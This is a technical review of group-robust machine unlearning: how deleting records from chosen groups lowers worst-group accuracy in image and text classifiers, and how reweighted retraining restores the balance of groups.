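# Group-robust machine unlearning: removing a group's data from a trained classifier without losing worst-group accuracy

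## What it means to remove a group from a trained classifier

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain training records. Much of the interest in it comes from privacy law. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data, and an organisation that has trained a model on that data has to consider the model as well as the files. It can always train a new model without the records, but doing this for every request costs too much when the model is large, so researchers also look for cheaper ways to edit the existing model.

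Tests of unlearning methods usually delete a random sample of the training data. But the people who ask for deletion may not be a random sample. If most of them belong to one group, the model can become less accurate for the rest of that group. In *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025) named the task of avoiding this loss and studied it in image classifiers.

### Classifiers, groups and shortcuts

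An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The networks in this literature have two parts. A feature extractor $f_\theta$ turns the picture $x$ into a list of numbers, its features (2,048 of them in ResNet-50, a standard image network). A final layer $h_\phi$ then computes a weighted sum of the features for each label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest sum. The whole classifier is $h_\phi(f_\theta(x))$, where $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the weights adjusted in training. The features can still encode that a bird is in front of water after the final layer has stopped using that information, so some tests for shortcuts examine the features as well as the predicted labels.

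A group, written $(y, a)$, is the set of all examples that share one label $y$ and one attribute value $a$. Two labels and two attribute values give four groups. Only the people who train and audit the classifier use the attribute annotations; the classifier never receives $a$ as an input. De Min and colleagues concede that these annotations may be hard to get in practice.

The running example here is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built to have a known flaw. They cut birds out of an existing photo collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The label is the type of bird and the attribute is the background. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, which gives these counts:

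| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The link between bird and background is a spurious correlation, or shortcut, because it holds in most of the training data but has nothing to do with what makes a bird a waterbird. A classifier that labelled each image by its background alone would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) right, but all 56 waterbirds on land wrong. Standard training minimises the average error over the training set. Those 56 images are only 1.2% of the set, so they do little to stop the model from learning the shortcut.

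### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy hides this kind of failure, so the usual measure is worst-group accuracy. Write $\text{Acc}(y,a)$ for the share of test images in group $(y,a)$ that the model labels correctly. Then

$$\text{WGA} = \min_{(y,a)} \text{Acc}(y,a).$$

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the standard way. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on the worst group. This gap could not be seen in its training accuracy, because the model labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 from that group. It had in effect memorised those 56 images without learning to recognise new ones like them reliably.

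The 97.3% is a weighted average. In the Waterbirds test set, each type of bird appears on land and on water equally often, because otherwise there would be too few pictures from the rare groups to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the skewed training set, so a model that mislabels 40% of the waterbirds on land loses less than half a point of average accuracy. De Min and colleagues count correct answers over the test set, and their original model (the model before any deletion, here a smaller ResNet-18) scores 87.7% overall and 56.6% on waterbirds on land. The difference in weighting probably explains part of the gap between 97.3% and 87.7%.

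Worst-group accuracy varies widely, even for the same training method and dataset. For standard training on Waterbirds, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) lists 62.6%, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists 69.1%, and *Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026) reports 11.8%. Training settings can cause differences this large. Sagawa and colleagues got 6.7% when they stopped standard training after a single pass over the data. A worst-group score after deletion is therefore of little use without the same model's score before deletion.

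Waterbirds also has some label noise. Jo and colleagues point to a known error in which three landbird species are labeled "waterbird". Correcting it raised the worst-group accuracy of one robust training method from 90.6% to 94.1%, so differences of two or three points between methods on this dataset deserve some suspicion.

### Two datasets of faces

*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 celebrity photographs, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The usual task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, with groups defined by hair color and sex. The rare group is blond men, who account for 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues got 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

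*FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) contains 108,501 face images, mostly from Flickr, balanced across seven race groups. De Min and colleagues use the dataset to predict age, with ethnicity as the attribute. Nine age bands and seven race groups make 63 groups instead of four. The task is hard, and their original model classifies only 57.2% of the test images correctly before unlearning.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

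A deletion request splits the training set into a forget set $D_f$, which contains the records to remove, and a retained set $D_r$, which contains the rest. If the request covers half of the waterbirds on land, $D_f$ has 28 pictures and $D_r$ has 4,767.

Exact unlearning means training a model on $D_r$ alone. When the training recipe and initial weights are the same as for the original model, this is plain retraining. Removal is guaranteed without testing because the deleted images were not used to train the new weights.

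Approximate unlearning starts from the original model and edits its weights until the model resembles a retrained one. De Min and colleagues, for instance, trained their original and retrained models for 30 passes over the data and limited the approximate methods to 10. Editing the weights does not guarantee that the model will resemble a retrained one, so the resemblance has to be tested. The tests usually check whether the two models score alike on a handful of measures, not whether their weights agree.

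Sometimes retraining is impossible. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, was trained on a dataset on the scale of a billion image-text pairs. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) notes that outsiders have neither access to that data nor the resources to train on it again. Approximate unlearning is then the only option, and there is no retrained model to compare the result with.

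### Four requests that go by one name

"Removing a group" can mean at least four things in this literature. They call for different, partly opposite, changes in a single number, the accuracy on waterbirds on land:

| Request | What goes | Accuracy on waterbirds on land should |
|---|---|---|
| Delete some members' records | 28 of the 56 pictures | stay where it was |
| Delete the group entirely | all 56, or the ability to recognise them | fall |
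| Break the link between label and attribute | the use of the background as a cue | rise |
| Delete a class that the model learned through a shortcut | all 1,113 waterbirds | fall to zero, as on water |

De Min and colleagues study requests to delete the records of some members of a group, which are the requests closest to privacy law. These people leave the dataset, while other members of their group keep using the model. Unlearning succeeds if the model treats the deleted pictures like pictures it has never seen and every group keeps the accuracy it had before.

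Deleting the group entirely means making the classifier stop recognising it. In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) set CLIP up to sort faces into young women, young men, old women and old men, and then tried to make it forget young women. They count it a success if accuracy on young women is low and accuracy on the other three groups is unchanged. The second condition is harder to meet, because the classifier must still give young women's faces one of the remaining labels, and it mostly labelled them "old woman". The methods in this experiment alter the representations of the text prompts or of the images, and don't remove any training records from the model.

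On a stricter reading of whole-group deletion, the model should behave as if the group had never been in the training data. De Min and colleagues describe earlier work on subclasses (such as cars within vehicles) in those terms. The two readings can require different results. A network that had never seen a waterbird on land might still classify some of them correctly from the bill or the feet, so reducing its accuracy on that group to zero would go further than deleting the records requires.

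Lu and Ji use the term "association unlearning" for breaking the link between a label and an attribute. It removes a learned relation, and the label, the attribute and every record may stay. The model should still tell waterbirds from landbirds, but without using the background. If this works, worst-group accuracy rises and the model makes fewer of the mistakes that the background would predict. In *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025) pursue the same goal by deleting records. In one experiment they put a small red patch on half of the bird pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and made the patched birds the forget set. Their target is a model retrained without the biased records. They report how much the differences between subgroups shrink. Although their purpose is a fairer model, they also check whether the deleted pictures have left traces,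 using a test that guesses whether a record was in the training data. They combine this measure of privacy with fairness, accuracy on the retained and forget sets, and efficiency in a single score.

Deleting a class means that the model should stop recognising, for example, waterbirds on any background. This goes wrong when the model recognised the class mainly by its background. In *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a standard method for forgetting a class tended to erase the background cue and leave much of what the model had learned about the class itself. Accuracy on the images that contradict the shortcut could even rise, which is a failure here, although it would count as success in association unlearning. They call this shortcut unlearning.

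Kwon and colleagues' experiment on a more strongly skewed version of Waterbirds (99.5 to 0.5) shows that an average can mislead in this setting too. On a balanced test set, the standard method left 23.5% accuracy on the forgotten class, which averages 45% on one kind of background and about 2% on the other. A retrained model scores zero on both. Comparing these results with other papers requires care because Kwon and colleagues use "worst-group accuracy" for the highest accuracy among the subgroups of the forgotten class, so a lower value is better.

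### Two aims that can conflict

Ordinary unlearning aims to produce a model close to one retrained without the removed data. When only part of a group's data is removed, De Min and colleagues also aim to keep the original model's accuracy on every group. These aims can conflict, because the retrained model may itself be less accurate on some groups than the original.

In the Waterbirds experiment, the original model correctly labelled 84.5% of the 28 pictures in the forget set, against 56.6% of the test pictures from the same group. The difference of 28 points is roughly what the model gained on those pictures from training on them, and it is what deletion ought to remove. Plain retraining removes most of it. Accuracy on the 28 pictures falls to 52.4%, close to the 49.4% that the retrained model scores on the group's test pictures. (Each of the 28 pictures is worth 3.6 points, and the figures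 average three runs, so the decimals mean little.) But accuracy on the group's test pictures also falls by about seven points. The model had learned something about waterbirds on land in general from the deleted pictures, as well as something specific to those pictures, and retraining without them loses both. An approximate method that perfectly matched the retrained model would have the same lower accuracy on the group.

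Aiming only to keep the original accuracy is no better, because the original model meets that aim without any data being removed. So when an edited model keeps its accuracy on the group the records came from, that accuracy alone doesn't show whether the method made up for the missing pictures or failed to remove them.

Accuracy on the forget set can sometimes show whether a model has forgotten the data, as on Waterbirds, where the original model was much more accurate on the forget set than on unseen examples from the same group. It is little help on CelebA, where the original model correctly classified 41.9% of the blond men in the forget set and 40.6% of blond men outside its training data, leaving almost no gap for a successful deletion to close. Showing forgetting there requires other evidence, such as tests that predict whether a record was in the training data.

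Removing the data and preserving worst-group accuracy are logically compatible aims. Exact unlearning forbids any use of the 28 deleted pictures, but it does not fix how often training samples the 28 that remain. De Min and colleagues use as their reference a model retrained with the old balance of groups restored (reweighted retraining), so their standard of comparison includes the aim of preserving worst-group accuracy. A method can be close to the reweighted model and several points away from the plainly retrained one, or the reverse, so whether it counts as good unlearning depends on which reference was chosen beforehand.

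## How the choice of records to delete changes the outcome

Deleting the same number of records can be harmless or damaging, depending on which groups they come from. Deleting 28 random pictures from Waterbirds would leave every group's share almost unchanged, while deleting 28 pictures of waterbirds on land would remove half of that group. The effect of unlearning therefore depends on who is likely to request deletion.

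### Who asks for deletion

There is little data on who asks to have their records removed from a training set, so researchers use data on a related right. Since 2014, Europeans have been able to ask search engines to remove results that appear in searches for their name. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019) analysed the 3.2 million web addresses that people asked Google to delist in the first five years.

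These requests are very unevenly distributed. Half of the web addresses came from France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and French internet users made requests almost twice as often as German or British ones. A thousand requesters, mostly law firms and reputation managers, made up 0.2% of the total but supplied 16% of the addresses. Google's reviewers also delisted 77% of the addresses that minors asked about, compared with 47% of those from other private individuals and 13% of those from politicians and officials.

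Organisations do not have to grant every request to erase data from their own files either. The European Data Protection Board brings together Europe's privacy regulators. Its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds for requesting erasure and five exceptions, including one for scientific research. Regulators collected answers from 764 organisations and found that some had trouble applying these rules. The forget set therefore depends on who requests erasure and which requests the organisation accepts.

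De Min and colleagues cite two findings to show that real requests are skewed, and both look weaker in the original studies. The first is that 44.4% of "unlearning requests to news websites" concern crime or professional wrongdoing. This matches the figures from Bertram and colleagues, who put 22.3% of the news URLs under crime and 22.1% under professional wrongdoing. But people sent these requests to Google, to hide articles from searches for their name. The articles stayed online, and no data was removed from a trained model. Across all kinds of website, the two categories make up only about 17% of requests.

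The second finding is that wealthier and better educated people are more likely to ask for their data to be deleted. De Min and colleagues attribute it to *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023), but Zhang, Pan and colleagues did not survey anyone for that paper. They assumed it to motivate an experiment. Their reference for wealth is a 2001 article on business planning in fast-growing family firms, which is an unlikely source for how people use a right that courts recognised in 2014. Their reference for education is an EU opinion survey.

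The summary of that survey, the European Commission's *The General Data Protection Regulation* (2019), reports that 36% of 27,524 respondents knew what the regulation was, rising to 53% among those who had stayed in education until age 20 or later. Thirteen percent had used the right to have their data deleted, but the summary doesn't break that figure down by education. A link between education and deletion requests is therefore plausible, but there is no real support here for a link with wealth. Skew in requests by country and purpose is well documented, at least for search results. The experiments below take all or most deletions from chosen groups, so they are best read as stress tests. De Min and colleagues describe a request from a single group as the worst case.

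### What plain retraining costs the deleted group

De Min and colleagues deleted 10%, 50% or 90% of one group's training records and retrained the classifier without them. The table shows test accuracy on that group (deleted-group accuracy), in percent.

| Dataset and group | Original model | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond men | about 41 | 39.6 | 34.4 | 25.4 |
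| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | about 57 | 57.4 | 49.4 | 41.7 |
| FairFace, Black people aged 20–29 | about 71 | 69.0 | 58.7 | 37.1 |

At a deletion ratio of 0.1, the losses are about as small as the variation between the three runs behind each figure, so they may be noise. At a ratio of 0.9, the losses are clear, at about 16 points on CelebA, 14 on Waterbirds and 32 on FairFace.

Overall test accuracy barely changes. On CelebA it is 95.9% both before and after the 0.9 deletion, because blond men are such a small part of the test set. The effect also occurs with text. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, deleting half of one group lowered that group's accuracy from 59.3% to 50.8%, while overall accuracy stayed at 82.3%.

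The Waterbirds result at 0.9 is surprisingly high. Only six of the 56 waterbirds on land remain in the training set, yet the retrained model still recognises 41.7% of new ones. Most of that ability must come from other data, presumably the 1,057 waterbirds on water and ImageNet, the large general image collection on which the networks had already trained.

### Why the loss differs between groups

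A simple model of classification helps to explain the pattern. Suppose a classifier has learned the correct probabilities for its training data. For a picture $x$ with attribute value $a$, its preference for label $y$ over another label $y'$ is then

$$\log\frac{P(y\mid x,a)}{P(y'\mid x,a)}=\log\frac{p(x\mid y,a)}{p(x\mid y',a)}+\log\frac{n_{y,a}}{n_{y',a}},$$

where $n_{y,a}$ is the number of training records in group $(y,a)$. The first term on the right is the evidence in the picture itself. The second reflects how common each label is among training examples with that attribute. The classifier can usually read $a$ off the picture. Real networks, which can memorise their training sets, follow this equation only loosely.

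Deleting a share $r$ of the group lowers the second term by $\log\frac{1}{1-r}$. The drop is 0.11 when $r$ is 0.1, 0.69 when it is 0.5 and 2.30 when it is 0.9, which roughly matches how the losses grow in the table. In the original Waterbirds training set, the pictures on land include one waterbird for every 62 landbirds. After the largest deletion they include one for every 583, which strengthens the shortcut from land to "landbird". Deletion also damages the first term, because the model has fewer examples from which to learn what the group looks like.

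An experiment on CelebA shows both effects. De Min and colleagues deleted 90% of the smallest group, blond men, and 90% of the largest, non-blond women. Blond men fell from 0.8% of the training set to 0.1%, and accuracy on them dropped by about 20 points. Non-blond women fell from 44% to 7%, but accuracy on them dropped only slightly. Roughly 140 images of blond men remained. About 7,000 images of non-blond women remained, still five times the number of blond men at the start. That many images are enough to learn from, and hair colour is usually easy to see, so a change in group frequencies rarely changes the classifier's prediction.

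Large groups can also need protection. De Min and colleagues count Black people aged 20–29 among FairFace's majority groups, yet at an unlearning ratio of 0.9 this group loses twice as much accuracy as blond men do. The likely reason is that age is hard to judge from a face, so the model relies on how common each age band is. Deleting 90% of the Black people aged 20–29 makes that age band rare among the Black people left in the data, and the model learns this new correlation as a shortcut.

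Two other results fit this account. First, the equalised odds difference rises from 5.5 points in the original model to 23.1 after retraining at 0.9. Here it measures how much the rate of "20–29" predictions differs between Black people and everyone else of the same true age status (in their twenties or not). Second, restoring the original balance of groups during retraining recovers most of the loss at 0.5, even though the deleted records are still missing.

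### Forget sets spread over several groups

Deletion requests may also come from many groups at once. De Min and colleagues tested this on FairFace by deleting half of the records in 1, 9 or 25 of the 63 groups. The second column shows accuracy for all groups that lost records, pooled together.

| Groups in the forget set | Deleted-group accuracy, original to retrained | Loss | Overall test accuracy, original to retrained |
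|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2 to 58.7 | 12.5 | 57.2 to 56.5 |
| 9 | 72.5 to 60.4 | 12.1 | 57.4 to 55.4 |
| 25 | 62.2 to 56.0 | 6.2 | 56.9 to 54.8 |

De Min and colleagues attribute the smaller loss at 25 groups to the forget set's growing resemblance to the whole training set. That is surely part of the reason, but the choice of age bands may explain why nine groups lose almost as much as one. The nine groups combine three races with the ages 3–9, 20–29 and 50–59. None of these bands are adjacent, so each becomes half as common relative to the bands the model is most likely to confuse it with. The 25 groups add two more races and the ages 30–39 and over 70. Now both 20–29 and 30–39 lose half their records, so the ratio between these two large neighbouring bands stays the same.

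The comparison is uneven because the 25 groups are harder to classify from the start and so have less accuracy to lose. Pooling can also hide a single group that does much worse than the rest. Overall accuracy falls more when the deletions are spread across groups, because the model loses more data in total. The drop is about two points with 9 or 25 groups and less than one point with a single group.

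### Uniform and skewed deletion in tabular data

Zhang and colleagues had asked a similar question about tables of personal records, using small neural networks with one hidden layer. They used three datasets: Adult (whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year), Bank (whether a client will open a term deposit) and COMPAS (whether a defendant will reoffend). They first deleted 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the training records at random. Retraining without those records showed no clear effect on fairness, which they measured by comparing how often the model gives favourable or correct predictions to a privileged and an unprivileged group.

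Deleting half of one group, such as half of the men or half of the women in Adult, still changed fairness only slightly after retraining, and accuracy moved by less than five percent. This appears to contradict the 12-point loss on FairFace at the same deletion ratio.

It probably isn't one, because Zhang and colleagues define a group differently, by the attribute alone, so it contains both high and low earners. If half of the women's records are deleted at random, the ratio of high to low earners among the remaining women is unchanged, and so is the frequency term in the equation above. An experiment equivalent to the image ones would delete half of the high-earning women. The tables are also large (Adult has 48,842 records), and fairness scores that compare two groups don't measure a loss that both share. The experiment is good evidence that uniform deletion does little harm at these ratios,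 but weak evidence about requests that depend on both the attribute and the label.

The exception was SISA, which splits the training data into parts called shards, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. A deletion then requires retraining only the affected shards. When Zhang and colleagues placed the people most likely to ask for deletion in the same shards, SISA came closer than ordinary retraining to equal rates of favourable predictions in nine of ten comparisons. They leave the cause to future work. Grouping people this way requires knowing in advance who is likely to ask, and the evidence on that, described above, is thin. On the two larger datasets, SISA was less accurate than a single model even before any deletion.

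### Searching for the hardest forget set

Even two pictures from the same group can affect a model very differently, and two research teams studied these differences directly in 2024.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, searched for the forget set that a model has most trouble forgetting. They gave each training record $z_i$ a weight $w_i$, equal to 1 if the record is in the forget set and 0 if not, and fixed the size of the set. The search has two levels. At the lower level it trains an unlearned model $\theta_u(w)$ that fits the retained records and avoids fitting the deleted ones:

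$$\theta_u(w)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i\big[(1-w_i)\,\ell(\theta;z_i)-w_i\,\ell(\theta;z_i)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the usual training loss. The upper level changes the weights to find records on which even this model has a low loss:

$$\min_w\ \sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta_u(w);z_i)+\gamma\lVert w\rVert_2^2.$$

The last term, with a small constant $\gamma$, keeps the search stable.

Testing every possible set is infeasible, so Fan and colleagues let each weight take any value between 0 and 1, alternated about twenty times between unlearning and updating the weights, and kept the records with the largest weights. Calculating how the unlearned model changes with each weight would normally take the most computation. They avoided this by updating the model with only the sign of each gradient, which makes the model's derivative with respect to the weights zero almost everywhere.

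The result was tested on CIFAR-10 by retraining models without the selected records. With random forget sets of 1% to 20% of the data, the retrained models correctly classified between 94.1% and 94.7% of the deleted images, about the same as on test images. With the hardest sets, they correctly classified every deleted image (the paper reports the error rate, 0.00%, as "unlearning accuracy"). This held at every set size, even when a fifth of the training set was deleted. Test accuracy was slightly higher than after random deletion, at 94.6% against 94.0%.

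Such records are better described as redundant than as "hardest to forget". Retraining from scratch did remove them, and the model still classifies them correctly because it learns the same thing from other images. Fan and colleagues show that the records outside the hardest set make an unusually efficient training set, which points to the same conclusion. They also suggest that their result calls for rethinking retraining as the definition of exact unlearning. That seems the wrong lesson, because the problem here is using forget-set accuracy as a sign of removal.

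Such a set is close to the best case for group accuracy. On CelebA, Fan and colleagues found that a large part of the hardest set consisted of blond women, who fit the link between hair colour and sex that the model has learned. A search for the deletions that most harm a group would need a different upper-level objective that maximises the loss on that group's test examples. It would probably select rare records that nothing else in the data can replace.

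The choice of records also changed which unlearning methods looked good. Fan and colleagues compared nine approximate methods with retraining by averaging the differences over four metrics, so zero means identical results on those metrics. On random forget sets of 10%, SalUn, which trains the model on false labels for the deleted records, came closest to retraining, with a difference of 1.9 points. On the hardest set, its difference was 24.5, larger than that of all five methods that don't use false labels. The smallest difference on that set, 0.08, came from a method that only continues training the last layers on the retained records. Removing a redundant forget set requires almost no change to the model, so methods that change it too much score badly on this test, while methods that barely change it can score well.

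### Memorisation and entanglement

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, identified two properties that make a forget set easy or difficult. One is memorisation, which is how much the model's answer on a record depends on having trained on that very record. The usual score for record $i$ in a training set $D$ is

$$\text{mem}(i)=P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained on } D)-P(\text{correct on } i\mid \text{trained on } D\setminus\{i\}).$$

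A typical picture of a common bird scores near zero because the model would classify it correctly without training on it. The score is near one for a strange picture that the model gets right only after training on it.

The other property is entanglement, the overlap between deleted and retained records in the model's feature space. If a deleted picture has nearly the same features as many retained ones, changing the model's answer on the deleted picture will tend to change its answers on the retained ones too.

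Zhao and colleagues built forget sets of 3,000 images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different levels of memorisation, and found that approximate methods did better when memorisation was low. Fan and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result because they measured difficulty differently. They searched for records on which the model stays accurate after unlearning, so their hardest records are those a model can classify without training on them. Such records are easy if difficulty means distance from a retrained model, because the original and retrained models already classify them the same way. The experiments in *Challenging Forgets* support this, since the methods that don't use false labels came closer to retraining on the hardest sets than on random ones.

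The choice of records matters for small groups because their members are less likely to have close substitutes elsewhere in the data. Earlier work showed that memorising unusual examples helps networks handle rare cases. When such examples are deleted, an unlearning method has more memorised information to remove, and the model loses more of what it needs to classify the rest of the group. The model's reliance on individual records can also make members of small groups easier to identify as training data.

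As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues proposed RUM, which splits the forget set by degree of memorisation and unlearns each part in turn. Later work on language models took up the idea and criticised it. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) objects mainly that memorisation scores take too much computation. An exact score requires training repeatedly with and without a record, while unlearning is meant to avoid retraining. A second objection is that RUM accounts for relations between records but not for how a single record's representation changes during unlearning.

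*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) extends the idea of entanglement to what leaks after unlearning. Its hypothesis is that unlearning can suppress an answer while leaving the internal pathways to it intact. If so, the degree of entanglement should still predict which prompts bring the forgotten content back. A two-label classifier offers fewer ways to recover forgotten content, so the idea doesn't carry over directly to Waterbirds.

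### What to record before deleting

An organisation has to examine a forget set before erasing it, because afterwards it can no longer count the records from each group or compare them with the rest of the data.

The basic entry is a table showing how many records each group has before deletion, how many will be deleted and how many will remain. Percentages alone mislead, as the CelebA counts above show. The counts should start from the original training set and include earlier requests, because small deletions add up. If ten requests each removed five of the 56 waterbirds on land, each would look minor, but only six records would remain.

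The table should also give each label's share among records with the same attribute, before and after deletion. Deleting half of the records of young Black adults from FairFace changes this share, while deleting a random half of all women's records from Adult leaves it roughly the same. For labels with a natural order, such as age bands, the neighbouring labels are the most important to check.

Measuring memorisation record by record takes too much compute. A rough substitute that takes almost none is the original model's accuracy on the forget set minus its accuracy on test examples from the same group. This gap is 8 points on FairFace at a ratio of 0.5, compared with 28 on Waterbirds and 1 on CelebA. A larger gap means the model depends more on the particular records in the forget set.

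To estimate how much the deleted and retained records overlap, one can pass them all through the original model's feature extractor and find each deleted record's nearest retained neighbours. Neighbours from the same group suggest that the retained data can make up for the deleted record. If the nearest neighbours of a deleted waterbird on land are mostly landbirds on land, the retained data contain little that can replace it, and editing the model to forget that picture may also disturb its predictions for the landbirds.

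## Retraining without the deleted records and restoring the balance of groups

Plain retraining lowers the deleted group's accuracy partly because the group becomes rarer in the training data. De Min and colleagues correct for this with reweighted retraining, which samples the group's remaining records more often. The network architecture, number of passes over the data and other settings stay the same as for the original model.

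### The reweighting rule

Let $n_g$ be the number of records from group $g$ in the original training set and $m_g$ the number that remain after deletion. Each retained record $i$ from group $g$ gets a weight, which the method then turns into a sampling probability:

$$w_g=\frac{n_g}{m_g},\qquad P(i)=\frac{w_{g(i)}}{\sum_j w_{g(j)}}.$$

In groups that lost no records, each record has a weight of 1. The weights within any group add up to $m_g\times n_g/m_g=n_g$, so the weights of the whole retained set add up to $N$, the size of the original training set. The chance that the next training example comes from group $g$ is therefore $n_g/N$, the group's original share.

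In Waterbirds, deleting 28 of the 56 images of waterbirds on land reduces the group's share of the training set from 1.17% (56 of 4,795) to 0.59% (28 of 4,767). Giving each of the remaining 28 images a sampling weight of $56/28=2$ restores the group's share of the sampled training data to 1.17%. If all 56 images are deleted, the weight is undefined, and no sampling scheme can restore the group.

The weights cancel the frequency shift of $\log\frac{1}{1-r}$ caused by deleting a share $r$ of the group, but they can't replace what the network would have learned from the deleted images.

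### Why deletion within the group has to be random

Original training minimises the average loss over all records. Grouping the records gives

$$L(\theta)=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,\bar\ell_g(\theta),$$

where $\bar\ell_g$ is the mean loss over all $n_g$ records of group $g$. Reweighted retraining keeps the factor $n_g/N$ but replaces $\bar\ell_g$ with the mean over the retained records, $\bar\ell_g^{\,\text{ret}}$. Since $\bar\ell_g=(1-r)\,\bar\ell_g^{\,\text{ret}}+r\,\bar\ell_g^{\,\text{del}}$, the two objectives differ for that group by

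$$\frac{n_g}{N}\;r\,\big(\bar\ell_g^{\,\text{del}}-\bar\ell_g^{\,\text{ret}}\big).$$

If the deleted records are a random sample of the group, this difference is zero on average for any fixed $\theta$. Otherwise the weights restore the group's size but not its original mix of examples. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) state the same condition more generally in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*. Group weights correct for a shift in the data only if the distribution of examples within each group stays the same.

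De Min and colleagues sampled their forget sets from within a group, so their experiments meet this condition, but real requests may not. Suppose the 28 deleted pictures include every gull on land. Doubling the weight of the remaining waterbirds on land restores the group's share, but the training data still contains no gulls on land.

Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, argue against expecting deletion requests to be random, because people may coordinate or react to what a model does with their data. They trained networks on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, deleted 9,000 in various orders and retrained. Test accuracy was 83.2% after random deletion and 81.6% after deleting the most valuable images first, based on an estimate of how much each image adds to test accuracy. It fell to 62.7% when they re-estimated the values after each batch of deletions.

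Cianfarani and Cohen designed these simulated requesters to do as much damage as possible, and they did not test any remedy. Reweighting would repair only the damage caused by changed group frequencies. Cianfarani and Cohen also analyse a simplified learner that memorises one label for each subpopulation. Its accuracy falls only when a subpopulation's last record is deleted, and if that subpopulation is a small part of a larger group, the group's count hardly changes.

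Before erasing anything, an organisation can partly check whether the deletion requests are random within a group by comparing the original model's mean loss on the group's records to be deleted with its mean loss on those to be kept. A large difference means that the requests are probably not random. A small difference is weaker evidence that they are, because two quite different sets of records can have the same mean loss.

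### Few records with large weights

Deleting 50 of the 56 waterbirds on land leaves six, each with a weight of $56/6\approx9.3$. If each pass draws as many pictures as the retained set contains, each of the six appears about 280 times in 30 passes instead of 30 times. Random cropping and flipping vary the pictures a little, but the birds and backgrounds stay the same. De Min and colleagues conclude that the network overfits these six pictures.

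Holstege and colleagues explain why full weights can be too large even when deletion is random. Large weights reduce bias, because the training mix comes closer to the target mix. They also increase variance, because the result depends more on a few particular records. For linear regression on $d$ features with two groups that differ only in their average outcome, Holstege and colleagues derive the best share to give a group:

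$$p^*=\frac{p_{\text{target}}+\eta\,p_{\text{train}}}{1+\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n\,(a_1-a_0)^2\,p_{\text{train}}(1-p_{\text{train}})}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training records, $\sigma^2$ is the noise, and $a_1-a_0$ is the difference between the groups. For deletion, $p_{\text{target}}$ is the group's original share and $p_{\text{train}}$ is its share after deletion. With unlimited data, $\eta$ is zero and the full correction is best, but with little data the best share moves back towards $p_{\text{train}}$.

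For a rare group, $n\,p_{\text{train}}(1-p_{\text{train}})$ is roughly $m_g$, and the best weight is roughly $(w_g+\eta)/(1+\eta)$. For example, with the 512 features of a ResNet-18 and assuming that $\sigma^2$ equals $(a_1-a_0)^2$, the best weight for six waterbirds on land is about 1.1 instead of 9.3. For the roughly 140 blond men left in CelebA after a 90% deletion, it is about 2.9 instead of 10. The exact numbers mean little because an image classifier is not a linear regression, but they suggest that the number of remaining records matters more than the share deleted.

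Holstege and colleagues propose learning the weights by holding out part of the training data, training on the rest with some initial weights, and adjusting those weights to lower the loss on the held-out part. This improved existing methods most when there was little data overall or few examples in the small groups. It would be hard to do with six pictures, since each one held out can't be used for training.

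### How much accuracy comes back

De Min and colleagues compared plain and reweighted retraining on four datasets. The table shows deleted-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Deletion ratio | Original | Plain retraining | Reweighted retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.5 | 40.6 | 34.4 | 41.3 |
| Waterbirds | 0.5 | 56.6 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| FairFace | 0.5 | 71.2 | 58.7 | 69.6 |
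| MultiNLI | 0.5 | 59.3 | 50.8 | 58.8 |
| CelebA | 0.9 | 41.1 | 25.4 | 35.9 |
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 55.9 | 41.7 | 43.0 |
| FairFace | 0.9 | 69.0 | 37.1 | 53.9 |

At a ratio of 0.5, reweighting recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy on every dataset except Waterbirds. At 0.9, it recovers about two thirds on CelebA and half on FairFace. The gains on Waterbirds (2.2 and 1.3 points) are smaller than the variation between runs, so there is no good evidence that reweighting helps on that dataset.

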